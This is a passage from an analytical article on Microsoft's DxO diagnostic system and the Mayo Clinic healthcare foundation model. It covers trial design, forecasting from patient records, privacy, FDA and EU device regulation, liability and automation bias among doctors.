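King told TechCrunch that by the end of the study there would be very convincing evidence on whether hospitals could deploy such systems more widely. That is a lot to expect from this design. Good results would justify letting doctors see DxO's advice under supervision, but testing whether the advice helps would require a randomised trial, which assigns people by chance to the new treatment or the usual one so that the two groups are otherwise alike.

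The 2024 AMIE study also used randomisation, but only to decide whether an actor spoke to AMIE or to a doctor first. The actors had no illness to treat, so there were no health outcomes to compare.

A randomised trial of DxO would compare doctors who have it with doctors who don't. Assigning individual patients at random would be awkward, because a doctor who learns something from DxO with one patient will remember it with the next. Researchers could randomise whole shifts or departments instead, but they would then need more patients, because patients on the same shift tend to get similar care.

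Even without that complication, the numbers get large. Suppose DxO halved the rate of death and permanent disability from misdiagnosis in emergency departments, from the estimated one patient in 350 to one in 700. A standard formula gives the number of patients needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, *p* and *q*:

patients per group = 7.84 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*p* − *q*)²

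With *p* at 1/350 and *q* at 1/700, a trial would need about 16,400 patients in each group, or nearly 33,000 in all. That is more than 300 times the size of the AMIE study, even though halving the rate would be a large benefit.

The trial would need fewer patients if it measured a more common outcome, such as return visits. If 10% of patients normally come back within a week and DxO cut that to 8%, about 3,200 patients in each group would be enough. But return visits are a poor substitute for what patients care about, because some people come back after their doctor missed something and others because their doctor sensibly told them to return if the pain got worse.

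## The healthcare model with Mayo Clinic and the forecast for 2027

While the Boston researchers test DxO, Microsoft is working with Mayo Clinic on a model that will be trained partly on Mayo patients' records. Suleyman has tied his boldest forecasts to this project. The model could fill some of DxO's gaps, since patient records cover treatment and what happened afterward as well as the diagnosis.

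### What Mayo and Microsoft agreed

Microsoft and Mayo Clinic announced the project on 2 June 2026 at Build, Microsoft's developer conference. Mayo supplies clinical expertise, de-identified patient data and "longitudinal insights", meaning knowledge of how patients' health changes over the years. Microsoft supplies engineers, AI research and cloud computing. Mayo will own the model.

Mayo's clinicians will use the model first and check its accuracy. Microsoft then plans to offer it through Azure Foundry, its cloud service for accessing AI models, so that hospitals anywhere could build it into their own software. Egypt Independent's *People are flooding AI chatbots with health questions* (2026), a repost of a CNN report, says that Mayo may also license the technology to other health institutions. Mayo also wants to give patients an assistant in its online portal, which could explain a diagnosis,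 describe the likely next steps in their care or answer questions about prevention.

Mayo owns the model even though Microsoft does the engineering, which is unusual. Ownership should give Mayo a say in who uses the model and for what, although the announcement doesn't explain how the two will share control or income once Microsoft has customers for it. Neither would tell CNN how much they are spending, and Suleyman said only that they were making "very material, long-term commitments to one another".

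The announcement doesn't include the model's size, the number of records it will learn from, or any test results. In October, Suleyman told TechCrunch that Microsoft planned to release the model in 2027, which was the main detail he added.

That is sooner than he suggested in June, when he told CNN it would take "many years" to make the model accurate enough for high-stakes health questions and for consumers. In Mayo's announcement the same week, however, he said that "frontier medical intelligence is around the corner". The 2027 forecast is compatible with the CNN remark if the release is an early version for clinicians and developers, who can check its answers, but not if Microsoft puts the model into Copilot Health that year and lets people rely on it to decide whether they need a doctor.

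### A trained model and a procedure

DxO is a procedure that runs on other companies' models, so Microsoft can move it to a new model whenever a better one comes out.

The Mayo project will produce a healthcare foundation model, a large model that is trained on medical data and that developers can adapt to many clinical tasks. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, until the model reproduces patterns in the data. Those patterns stay in the model regardless of later instructions.

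This matters when something goes wrong. If DxO keeps ordering a pointless test, an engineer can read the panel's debate and rewrite an instruction the same afternoon. A trained model might learn that women with chest pain rarely have heart disease, because the doctors who wrote its training records rarely looked for it. No written instruction causes that error, so the developers may need different data and another round of training.

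The two projects are also at different stages. Microsoft has published scores for DxO, and King told The Verge that testing in Boston would begin within the next couple of months, as Yildirim (2026) reported in *Microsoft Says Its New AI Is More Than Twice as Good*. That is the most specific start date available for the study. The Mayo model has no public results yet.

Suleyman described DxO to TechCrunch as part of the infrastructure Microsoft is building for healthcare. He evidently expects it to work with the Mayo model, but Sizov's account of the interview doesn't include a plan for combining them, and Mayo's announcement doesn't mention DxO.

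The simplest way would be to run DxO's panel on the Mayo model. It is hard to guess whether that would help, since the panel has helped some models far more than others. Microsoft would become less dependent on OpenAI, but would then depend on a model that Mayo owns.

A more interesting combination would use the Mayo model to estimate how likely each diagnosis is. Dr. Hypothesis, the panel role that ranks the possible diagnoses, currently relies on a language model's own estimates. A model trained on medical records could base those estimates on what happened to similar patients.

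### How a model learns from patient records

Mayo and Microsoft haven't described in any detail how the model works. An assistant that talks to patients has to handle ordinary language, so its training presumably includes text. But Suleyman also wants to forecast how a patient's record will develop, and developers have a more direct method for that than training on text.

A medical record is largely a list of dated events, such as visits, test results, diagnoses and prescriptions. Developers turn each event into a code called a token. There might be one token for a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes, another for a prescription of the drug metformin, and a different one for each level of kidney test result, such as normal, slightly low or very low. The developers put each patient's tokens in order and usually also encode the time between them, because two falls in a week mean something different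 from two falls in ten years.

Training then works much as it does for a language model, with events in place of words. The model sees the start of a patient's record and gives a probability to every event that could come next. The software compares this with what did come next and calculates a penalty:

penalty = −ln(*p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model assigned to the event that happened, and ln is the natural logarithm. The penalty is 2.30 if that probability was 10%, and 1.61 if it was 20%. The software adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the penalty, then repeats this across millions of records. Penalties fall when the model assigns a higher probability to worse kidney results after years of diabetes, so training adjusts the parameters in that direction without anyone having to enter a rule that diabetes can damage the kidneys.

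Predicting only the next event is of limited use, since it is often another appointment. To forecast further ahead, the model has to predict a series of events.

Take an invented patient, a woman of 61 with diabetes, high blood pressure and a worsening kidney test. To keep the sums short, assume that only three things can happen next. The model gives a 70% chance to a routine appointment, 20% to a prescription for a drug that protects the kidneys, and 10% to an emergency admission. If the appointment comes first, the chance that the event after it is an admission is still 10%. If the prescription comes first, it is 5%. The chance of an admission within two events is therefore:

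0.10 + (0.70 × 0.10) + (0.20 × 0.05) = 0.18, or 18%

A real model may have thousands of possible events and forecast dozens of steps ahead, which gives far too many paths to add up, so the software samples them. It picks a next event at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities, adds it to the record, and repeats this until it has generated a possible future for the patient. It might generate 1,000 futures this way. If 180 of them include an emergency admission, the forecast is 18%.

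Sampling more futures makes the forecast more precise. The 95% margin of error is about 7.5 percentage points either way with 100 futures and about 2.4 with 1,000. This margin covers only random sampling error. If the model has learned the wrong probabilities, more samples won't correct the forecast.

Another peculiarity of records is that they show when a doctor noticed an illness, not when it began. A model may learn that doctors often order a certain blood test shortly before diagnosing cancer. A forecast based on that order would be right but would add very little, because the doctor who ordered the test already suspected cancer. To be useful, a model has to predict the illness before a doctor suspects it.

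### Two models that already do this

European researchers published one of the best-known examples, Delphi-2M, in *Nature* in 2025. They trained it on data from 400,000 participants in UK Biobank, a British research project that follows volunteers' health. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Medical world models in healthcare*, a review of the field, that Delphi-2M uses a person's past illnesses to predict the rates of more than 1,000 diseases. It can also generate possible futures up to 20 years long.

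A rate becomes a probability through a standard formula:

probability = 1 − e^(−rate × years)

A disease with a constant rate of 0.02 a year would have an 18% chance of appearing within ten years. But the rate generally changes as people get older and develop other conditions, so it helps to generate whole futures, updating the rates along the way.

The developers tested how well Delphi-2M ranked people by risk. They compared people who later developed a disease with others of the same sex and a similar age who didn't. On average across the diseases, the model gave the higher risk to the person who developed the disease about 76% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. For forecasts ten years ahead, the figure was about 70%. The developers also ran the model on the records of 1.9 million people in Denmark without changing any of its parameters, and the average was 67%.

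A health service could use figures like these to decide whom to invite for screening. They are not nearly good enough to predict what will happen to an individual patient, though they are averages, and the results vary widely between diseases.

The other example is Comet, a family of models that Microsoft's research division, the medical-records company Epic and researchers at Yale described in August 2025. They trained the models on 115 billion events from the de-identified records of 118 million patients. The records came from Cosmos, a database in which Epic pools data from 310 health systems.

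They then gave the models 78 tasks, including predicting diagnoses, the course of a disease and how long patients would stay in hospital. Comet answered by generating futures and counting, as in the example above. It generally matched or beat models that the researchers had trained for a single task. Its predictions also kept improving as the researchers used bigger models and more data, which is probably the best technical reason to share some of Suleyman's optimism.

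Microsoft has therefore already helped train a model on data from far more patients than Mayo is likely to have. Mayo writes on the Milken Institute's website that its de-identified dataset covers 13 million people, about a ninth of the number whose data trained Comet. The Mayo data may make up for this by being more detailed. Comet used coded entries such as diagnoses, prescriptions and test results, whereas Mayo calls its dataset multimodal, meaning it combines several kinds of data. Pathology slides and heart scans contain a lot of information that the codes leave out. Egypt Independent reports that Mayo has already built smaller models that help detect heart disease and diagnose pancreatic cancer.

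The teams behind Delphi-2M and Comet tested their models on events that had already happened. Doctors didn't act on the forecasts, so the results don't show whether patients would have been better off if they had. This is typical of the field. Fan and colleagues screened 1,455 papers and other records for models that represent how a patient's condition changes over time, and only 14 studies met their strict definition. They found that most current work looks back at old data, handles a single task or has not reached patients.

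Some newer projects try to include treatment. Fan and colleagues mention EHRWorld, which simulates long stretches of a patient's record, and two systems called CLARITY and MeWM, which simulate how a disease might develop under different treatments. Another, Brain-WM, predicts the sequence of treatments and the future scans of patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. Fan and colleagues warn that a model that can generate realistic futures can just as easily generate plausible ones that are medically wrong.

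### What Suleyman expects

Suleyman made his forecasts in the October interview with TechCrunch. Сизов reports them in Ukrainian, so the original wording may differ slightly. Suleyman believes that in 2027 Microsoft will be close to a breakthrough for medical records like the one AI has had in computer programming. He thinks AI will be able to forecast very accurately how a patient's record might develop, and called that kind of prediction gold dust for a clinician.

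He also expects healthcare models to become ten times more capable in the next 24 to 36 months, or between October 2028 and October 2029. He bases this on a flywheel effect, in which a company puts a model into use, watches where it fails, fixes those failures and releases a better version, with the cycle speeding up as it repeats. He thinks this happened first with chatbots, then with coding, and will start next year with medical records and clinical decision support.

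Suleyman forecasts only that a breakthrough will be close in 2027, so if the year ends without any great change, he could still say that one is close. The 2027 release will be easier to judge, because people can check whether Microsoft has made the model available.

"Ten times" is unclear without a unit. If it means a tenth as many mistakes, DxO on GPT-5 would go from missing 17% of the NEJM cases to under 2%. That is conceivable for written cases with known answers, but much less likely for forecasts. Delphi-2M ranks about 24 pairs in 100 the wrong way round, and a tenfold improvement would bring this down to two or three. Some of those mistakes come from a shortage of data, which Mayo might fix, but others come from chance events that can't be predicted from medical records, such as a healthy man catching a serious infection on holiday three years later.

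Suleyman might instead mean that models will handle ten times as many tasks or cost a tenth as much to run. Either could happen without any forecast becoming more accurate.

### Why patients are harder than code

Coding suits the flywheel unusually well. A model writes a program, a computer runs it, and the tests pass or fail within seconds. If they fail, the model can try again from the same starting point, thousands of times if necessary. Developers can train models on all these attempts, and a program that crashes in a test does no harm.

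Each patient provides only one outcome, which may take years to observe. Google's AMIE researchers waited eight weeks for each patient's final diagnosis. If a team waited that long for results on each version before starting the next, it could test about 13 versions in 24 months, or 19 in 36. A team working on five-year forecasts of heart attacks couldn't finish testing one version in either period.

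Suleyman could reasonably reply that the outcomes are already in the records. Developers can give a model everything in a patient's record up to 2020, ask it to forecast the next five years, and immediately check the forecast against the rest of the record. They can do this for millions of patients. For forecasting alone, medicine is therefore more like coding than it first appears. Having the outcomes on record also made it possible to test Comet on 78 tasks.

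The comparison gets much weaker when a doctor uses the forecast to choose a treatment. Old records don't show what would have happened to patients under a different treatment from the one they received. Doctors also don't choose treatments at random, which causes a problem statisticians call confounding. For example, a drug for severe illness goes mostly to severely ill people, who are more likely to die with or without it.

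The invented figures below are for 2,000 patients with the same disease. In both groups, the drug cuts the death rate by a third.

| | Given the drug | Deaths | Not given the drug | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe illness | 800 | 160 (20%) | 200 | 60 (30%) |
| Mild illness | 200 | 4 (2%) | 800 | 24 (3%) |
| All patients | 1,000 | 164 (16.4%) | 1,000 | 84 (8.4%) |

Across all the patients, those who took the drug died almost twice as often as those who didn't. A model that couldn't tell severe illness from mild would learn to predict more deaths after a prescription. That forecast would be correct, but a doctor who read it as advice would stop prescribing a drug that saves lives.

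The model can account for how ill each patient was if the records show it, which is a good argument for using detailed data like Mayo's. It is harder to account for what the doctor noticed but didn't write down. For example, a doctor may have chosen a gentler treatment because the patient looked frail.

Fan and colleagues therefore distinguish four abilities that need different evidence: forecasting a patient's course, simulating the effect of a treatment, comparing treatments for the same patient, and planning care. Suleyman's forecast is about the first. Mayo's announcement goes further, since the model is supposed to support "more personalized treatment decisions".

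The flywheel could also make an accurate forecast worse. Suppose the model correctly gives each of 100 patients a 30% risk of a stroke. Their doctors see the warning and treat them, which halves the risk, so 15 have strokes instead of 30. The forecast then looks too high, even though it prompted the treatment that prevented 15 strokes. When the developers retrain the model on these records, it gives similar patients a 15% risk. If that is too low to prompt treatment, doctors stop treating such patients and 30 in 100 have strokes again.

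Developers can guard against this by recording which forecasts doctors saw and what they did next. Better still, where it is ethical, they can withhold the forecast from some doctors at random and compare the results. A hospital can arrange this more easily than a software company, which may be the most valuable thing about having Mayo as a partner. Mayo says it will continuously test and refine the model in its own clinics, but it hasn't described how. Its method will determine whether the refinement improves care or only makes the model better at imitating past care.

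Suleyman's analogy should hold for some tasks. When a model summarises a long record and leaves out an allergy, the doctor can correct it immediately. Doctors can also check a forecast of tomorrow's potassium level against the next day's blood test. If there is a breakthrough in 2027, it will most likely be in summaries and short-range forecasts.

### Records from one health system

Mayo describes its 13 million patients as people "with serious and complex disease". Many travelled a long way to see its specialists after other doctors had failed to help. They had to be able to get there, and somebody had to pay. This population is close to ideal for learning about rare diseases, but less suitable for learning how often a headache has no serious cause.

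Suppose one in 20 Mayo patients with a certain set of symptoms has a rare disease, compared with one in 1,000 at an ordinary family practice. A patient's blood test gives a result ten times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. At Mayo, this raises the odds of the disease from 1:19 to 10:19, a probability of about 34%. At the family practice, it raises them from 1:999 to 10:999, or about 1%. A model trained only on Mayo's patients could produce the 34% estimate for a patient at the family practice.

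This resembles the weakness of the NEJM cases, where every patient had something wrong. It is easier to fix with records than with journal articles, because a hospital can adjust the model's probabilities to fit its own patients if it has enough records and someone who knows how. A small rural clinic, which would gain most from expert advice, may lack both.

Some differences are harder to correct. Mayo's doctors can order tests that other hospitals don't have, so the model may rely on results that will be missing elsewhere. Patients who come for a second opinion often go home afterwards, and their records at Mayo may stop just when treatment starts. A model might count the lack of later records as good health. And if some groups seldom reach Mayo, the model will have few examples to learn from and may do worse for them without anyone at Mayo noticing.

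Mayo plans to start with its own patients, which is sensible because the model should work best for them. For the same reason, success there will reveal little about how the model performs elsewhere, and Microsoft plans to offer it to organisations around the world. The Delphi-2M researchers set a useful example by testing their model in a second country without adjusting it and publishing the lower score. Mayo and Microsoft could run similar tests at several outside hospitals, including some that treat poorer patients, and publish the results before the model goes on Azure.

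### Privacy and consent

Mayo's main privacy assurance is that it has de-identified the data. CNN calls the data "anonymized", which sounds more final. American health privacy law allows two methods of de-identification, and both leave a small risk that someone could be identified. A hospital can remove 18 kinds of identifying detail, including names, addresses and most exact dates, or it can have an expert confirm that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. Mayo describes its dataset as certified, which suggests it used the second method.

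The details that make a record useful for training also make it distinctive. A neighbour might know four things about a patient, such as the year she broke her hip and that she once reacted badly to penicillin. If each fact is true of one person in 100 and the facts are unrelated, all four will fit one person in 100 million, so among 13 million records they probably fit only hers. Anyone who knew these facts and could search the dataset could then read the rest of her history.

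Few people will be able to search the patient data, and restricting access is largely a matter of security. A trained model brings a different risk, because models sometimes memorise parts of their training data. Someone could enter the beginning of a real person's medical history and see whether the model completes it with what happened next. Developers can test for this before release by checking whether the model completes records from its training data suspiciously better than similar records it was not trained on. The test matters more for the Mayo model than for one used only inside the hospital, because Microsoft intends to let outside organisations use it.

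Mayo also presents its ownership of the model as a safeguard, linking it to patient trust and "responsible stewardship" of clinical data. This argument has some force, because a non-profit hospital has more to lose from betraying its patients than a cloud company does, and it can refuse uses it dislikes. But ownership gives control to Mayo, not patients. The announcement doesn't mention whether patients agreed to this use of their records, whether they can opt out, or whether Microsoft's staff can see the data.

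American law generally doesn't require a hospital to ask patients before it uses de-identified records. There are also practical reasons not to ask. Mayo couldn't reach all 13 million people, some of whom have died, and those who answered would probably differ from those who didn't, which would make the data even less representative. But many patients would be surprised to learn that their records had helped train a commercial product, and people who distrust a hospital tell it less. Letting patients opt out would be a reasonable compromise. Mayo would lose few records if most patients are happy to take part, and it ought to know if many are not.

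Suleyman and King have seen a project run into trouble over patient data before. In 2017 Britain's data protection regulator ruled that the Royal Free hospital trust in London had broken the law when it gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test an app for detecting kidney injury. Unlike Mayo's records, those identified the patients. The regulator ruled against the hospital, not DeepMind, largely because the hospital hadn't properly told patients how it was using their data and they wouldn't have expected that use.

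The flywheel will raise the question of consent again after the release. Correcting the model's mistakes requires new records that show what happened to the patients it made forecasts about. Mayo can get these from its own clinics. Once other hospitals use the model through Azure, Microsoft and Mayo will have to decide whether to train it on those hospitals' records, and somebody will have to tell their patients.

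## Rules and responsibility if the system is put into use

Suleyman wants Microsoft to have first-rate products for clinical decision support within a few years. US law would treat some of them as medical devices and leave others largely unregulated, depending on who uses the software, what kind of data it reads and how quickly someone has to act on its advice.

### What Microsoft already offers

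Microsoft sells dictation software for doctors' notes and reporting software for radiologists. Much of this business came from Nuance, a speech-recognition company that Microsoft bought in 2022 for nearly $20 billion. Microsoft's consumer service, Copilot Health, combines a person's medical records, lab results and data from wearable devices. According to PYMNTS, Microsoft says it does not intend the service to give clinical diagnoses.

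A project with Oxford University's oncology department comes closer to decision support. Microsoft's *Agentic AI in action* (2025) describes three AI agents the partners built to summarise patients' charts, work out the stage of a cancer and draft treatment plans. A panel of specialists then reviews the plans. Microsoft expected a hospital pilot to begin in early 2026.

Microsoft presents DxO as research and hasn't announced it as part of any of these products. But according to Сизов, Suleyman told TechCrunch that he wants to speed up the technology's arrival and that the focus on health could set Microsoft apart from other leading AI labs.

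### When software is a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the US, including software intended to diagnose or treat disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians. The agency explains how it interprets the exemption in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it last revised on 29 January. Exempt software must meet all four of these conditions:

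1. It doesn't process medical images, or signals such as the electrical trace of a heartbeat.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, lab results, written reports and published guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional with recommendations and doesn't replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

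The guidance isn't binding, but it tells companies what the agency intends to enforce.

**DxO advising a doctor** would meet the first two conditions if it worked as it did on SDBench, where it read descriptions of CT scans. The FDA counts a radiologist's report as medical information. If a hospital let the base model examine the scan itself, the software would count as a device.

The third condition is awkward because SDBench rewards a single firm answer. A ranked list of possible diagnoses meets the condition, but a specific diagnosis doesn't. In January the FDA said it would not enforce the rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples, which closely resembles DxO, is software that suggests possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and lab results, and offers just one when the alternatives are highly improbable.

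FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) calls the new position "a bit confusing", since the guidance still states that a specific diagnostic output fails the condition. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) adds that developers have no clear way to judge when a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate". Microsoft could avoid most of this uncertainty by showing doctors the three leading diagnoses that Dr. Hypothesis already keeps.

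The fourth condition is the hardest for DxO to meet. Software for urgent decisions fails it, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning. DxO would therefore almost certainly count as a device if used in an emergency department, one of the settings for the Boston study. It has a better chance of exemption in a clinic where the doctor has a week to think about the case.

Even there, the doctor must be able to find out what the advice is based on. The FDA gives the example of software trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites to suggest what to do after a mammogram. It is a device because its maker doesn't tell doctors enough about the patients in the data, the information the software uses or the factors behind each recommendation. This problem is bigger for DxO because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5's training data. The panel's written debate would help, because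 a doctor could check its arguments against the patient's record. But a language model's stated reasons don't always match how it reached its answer, so Microsoft would be wise to assume that DxO is a device.

**DxO questioning a patient directly** is a simpler case, because software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers is a device even if it explains its reasoning. The FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk products, but software that assesses whether chest pain can wait is not low-risk. Microsoft could instead have DxO interview the patient and send its conclusions only to the doctor. The four conditions would then apply, including the one about urgency.

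The legal definition of a device depends on its intended use, so Microsoft's statement that Copilot Health isn't for diagnosis matters legally. But it isn't decisive, because the FDA can also consider how a company promotes a product. Microsoft weakens its case by describing Copilot Health as an early step toward "medical superintelligence".

A company that used the Mayo model to build a diagnostic app would normally count as the maker of a medical device and have to show that the app was safe and effective. It is less clear whether the model itself would be a device. GPT-5 is a general product, but the Mayo model has a medical purpose, though a very broad one. It is supposed to support "the broadest scope of clinical reasoning and healthcare use cases", according to *Microsoft and Mayo Clinic develop AI healthcare model* (Rogerson, 2026).

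The rules for forecasts from Mayo's model would depend on how far ahead it predicts. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce its requirements for software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. But the agency will oversee the same software as a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Software that analyses images is also a device, so using the scans and slides that could make the model better than its rivals would bring more of its uses under regulation.

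The European Union's written rules are stricter. Its Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent exemption for advice that a doctor can check. Under Rule 11, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least a class IIa device, which an outside body must assess. If a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm, the software belongs in class III, the strictest class.

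### What approval would involve

Regulating DxO as a medical device wouldn't guarantee that it had been tested in a clinical trial. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) points out that many AI devices reach the US market by routes that don't require a prospective study, and that recalls are concentrated among products without clinical validation.

The FDA's existing methods also suit narrower software. Developers usually test a representative sample of a device's inputs and outputs. In an August discussion paper on possible new approaches, the agency acknowledged that generative AI may have too many possible inputs and outputs for this to be practical. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026) quotes the passage.

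One proposal is a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on a doctor's training. According to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), developers would first test their software on benchmarks and then confirm the results in clinical use. The FDA would set its expectations according to how independently the software acts and how much is at stake for the patient. Testing on SDBench followed by a study with patients would fit this approach fairly well.

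The proposals in the FDA's discussion paper are not yet policy. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the paper contains 26 questions and doesn't address whether the FDA has the legal authority for its proposals. Comments closed on 19 October, three days before Microsoft published its results.

### Replacing the base model

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and generally requires another submission when a change is needed. If the FDA authorised DxO running on GPT-5 and then required a new submission for every new base model, DxO would lose much of the advantage of working with any model. Microsoft might not be able to keep using GPT-5 either, because AI companies retire models.

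A predetermined change control plan offers a partial solution. In its original application, the maker describes future changes and how it will test them, and it can then make those changes without a new submission. The FDA finalised its advice on these plans in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes research showing that most makers of AI devices don't use one. A plan could easily cover retraining a familiar model on more scans, but it is much harder to write one for a model that another company hasn't built yet.

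Regulators would first have to decide whether DxO with a different base model is still the same device. DxO's accuracy varied so much between base models that approval of one version shouldn't automatically cover another. Testing the base models alone wouldn't be enough, because GPT-5 did better than GPT-5.5 when tested alone but worse inside DxO.

They would also have to set a pass mark, and a higher overall score might not be enough. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 cases, the old version might get 830 right and the new one 870. The new version could have solved 100 cases that the old one missed but failed 60 that the old one got right. If those 60 include many strokes, the hospital may be better off without the upgrade.

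Small drops in accuracy are hard to detect. Researchers would need about 2,600 cases for each version of the system to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 83% to 80%, if each version were tested on separate cases. Testing both versions on the same cases would require fewer, but SDBench has only 629.

A supplier might also change a model without changing its name. Katten notes that monitoring after approval may have to cover the underlying foundation model as well as the device maker's own software. Microsoft could require suppliers to provide a fixed version and announce any changes, and regularly rerun a set of test cases to check whether the model has changed.

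The FDA has also asked about a voluntary scheme in which model developers would give it confidential information to use when reviewing other companies' devices. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that filing this information wouldn't authorise a model for any medical use, and that device makers would still have to prove their products safe and effective. Microsoft would therefore remain responsible for DxO if it sold the system, even though the most important part came from OpenAI.

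### Who answers for a wrong diagnosis

In the US, the treating doctor is the person most likely to be blamed. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues describe a "double bind" in malpractice law, which holds doctors responsible whether they follow harmful AI advice or ignore helpful advice. If DxO flagged a possible blood clot and the doctor disagreed, its log could be used as evidence against the doctor. The doctor would still have to explain why they relied on DxO if it wrongly ruled out the clot.

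Malpractice cases usually compare a doctor's conduct with what a competent colleague would have done. Doctors have no settled practice for using software like DxO, so it is hard to know what that colleague would do. If most hospitals adopted it, a doctor who failed to consult it might look negligent.

A hospital is generally legally responsible for its employees' negligence. It could also be at fault for choosing unsuitable software, training staff badly or ignoring reports of errors.

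A patient could sue the developer over a defective product, but American courts haven't fully settled when software counts as a product. The developer would also argue that the doctor made the final decision. The FDA's exemption strengthens that argument, because exempt software must let the doctor check its advice instead of relying mainly on it. For devices that aren't exempt, the Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* in 2008 that approval through the FDA's strictest process blocks many state-law claims against the maker. Makers get much less protection for devices that the agency clears because they resemble existing ones.

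Some legal scholars want developers to bear more liability the more autonomously their software acts. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues object that this assumes a clear boundary between assisting a doctor and acting alone. A doctor who approves 40 recommendations an hour is formally in charge of every one but can't have checked them all properly.

The Mayo model would complicate matters further because a patient harmed by an app might have claims against the hospital, the app's developer, Microsoft and Mayo, which owns the model, and each could blame another. Contracts can determine which company pays, but the patient would still have to prove what went wrong. A new EU directive makes that easier to prove for products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect when one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult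 to prove.

### How doctors respond to AI advice

These rules depend on doctors to tell good advice from bad. The FDA's guidance warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system. A doctor may follow a wrong suggestion, or fail to act because the software didn't prompt them.

In a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested whether errors in AI advice mislead doctors. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases, with ChatGPT advice they could consult or ignore. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. All 44 had taken a course on using AI, but those given the errors averaged 73%, against 85% for the others. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, they lowered scores on those cases by roughly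 24 percentage points. The trial was small and used an older model, but a newer model's rarer errors could be harder to spot if doctors are used to it being right.

Clinicians also ignore warnings. Korom and colleagues' *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 Kenyan clinics run by Penda Health, which worked with OpenAI on the study. Software checked clinicians' decisions during visits and raised a red alert for the most serious concerns. Clinicians who had the software made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. They left more than a third of the red alerts unresolved at first, and about a fifth after the clinics coached staff and encouraged them to use the tool.

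Some of those alerts were probably wrong, so the ideal figure isn't zero. The two studies also suggest that coaching that makes clinicians act on more warnings could make them follow more bad advice. A trial of DxO should therefore measure how often doctors reject its mistakes as well as how often they accept its correct diagnoses.

### Scarce expertise and Microsoft's business

King justifies DxO by the shortage of medical expertise, which is real. The World Health Organization projects a shortfall of about 11 million health workers by 2030, mostly in poorer countries. Microsoft hopes to make money from DxO, but that wouldn't make it less useful in those countries.

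But this way of describing the problem suits a company that sells expertise as software. Many clinics are also short of nurses, drugs and scanners, which a better diagnosis won't supply. The places with the worst shortages can pay the least, while American hospitals already buy Microsoft's products. PYMNTS reports that US health spending is approaching 20% of the economy, and that Microsoft estimates up to a quarter of that spending does little for patients. That would be up to 5% of the economy, and a company that could save even a small part of it would have a very large business.

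The scarcity argument also conflicts with the main safeguard, which is a doctor's review. Under both the FDA's exemption and malpractice law, doctors are supposed to check the software's advice, but King says their time is scarce. If a proper check takes as long as working through the case, DxO may improve the diagnosis but won't let the doctor see more patients. If doctors skip the check to save time, they will still be responsible for the software's mistakes.
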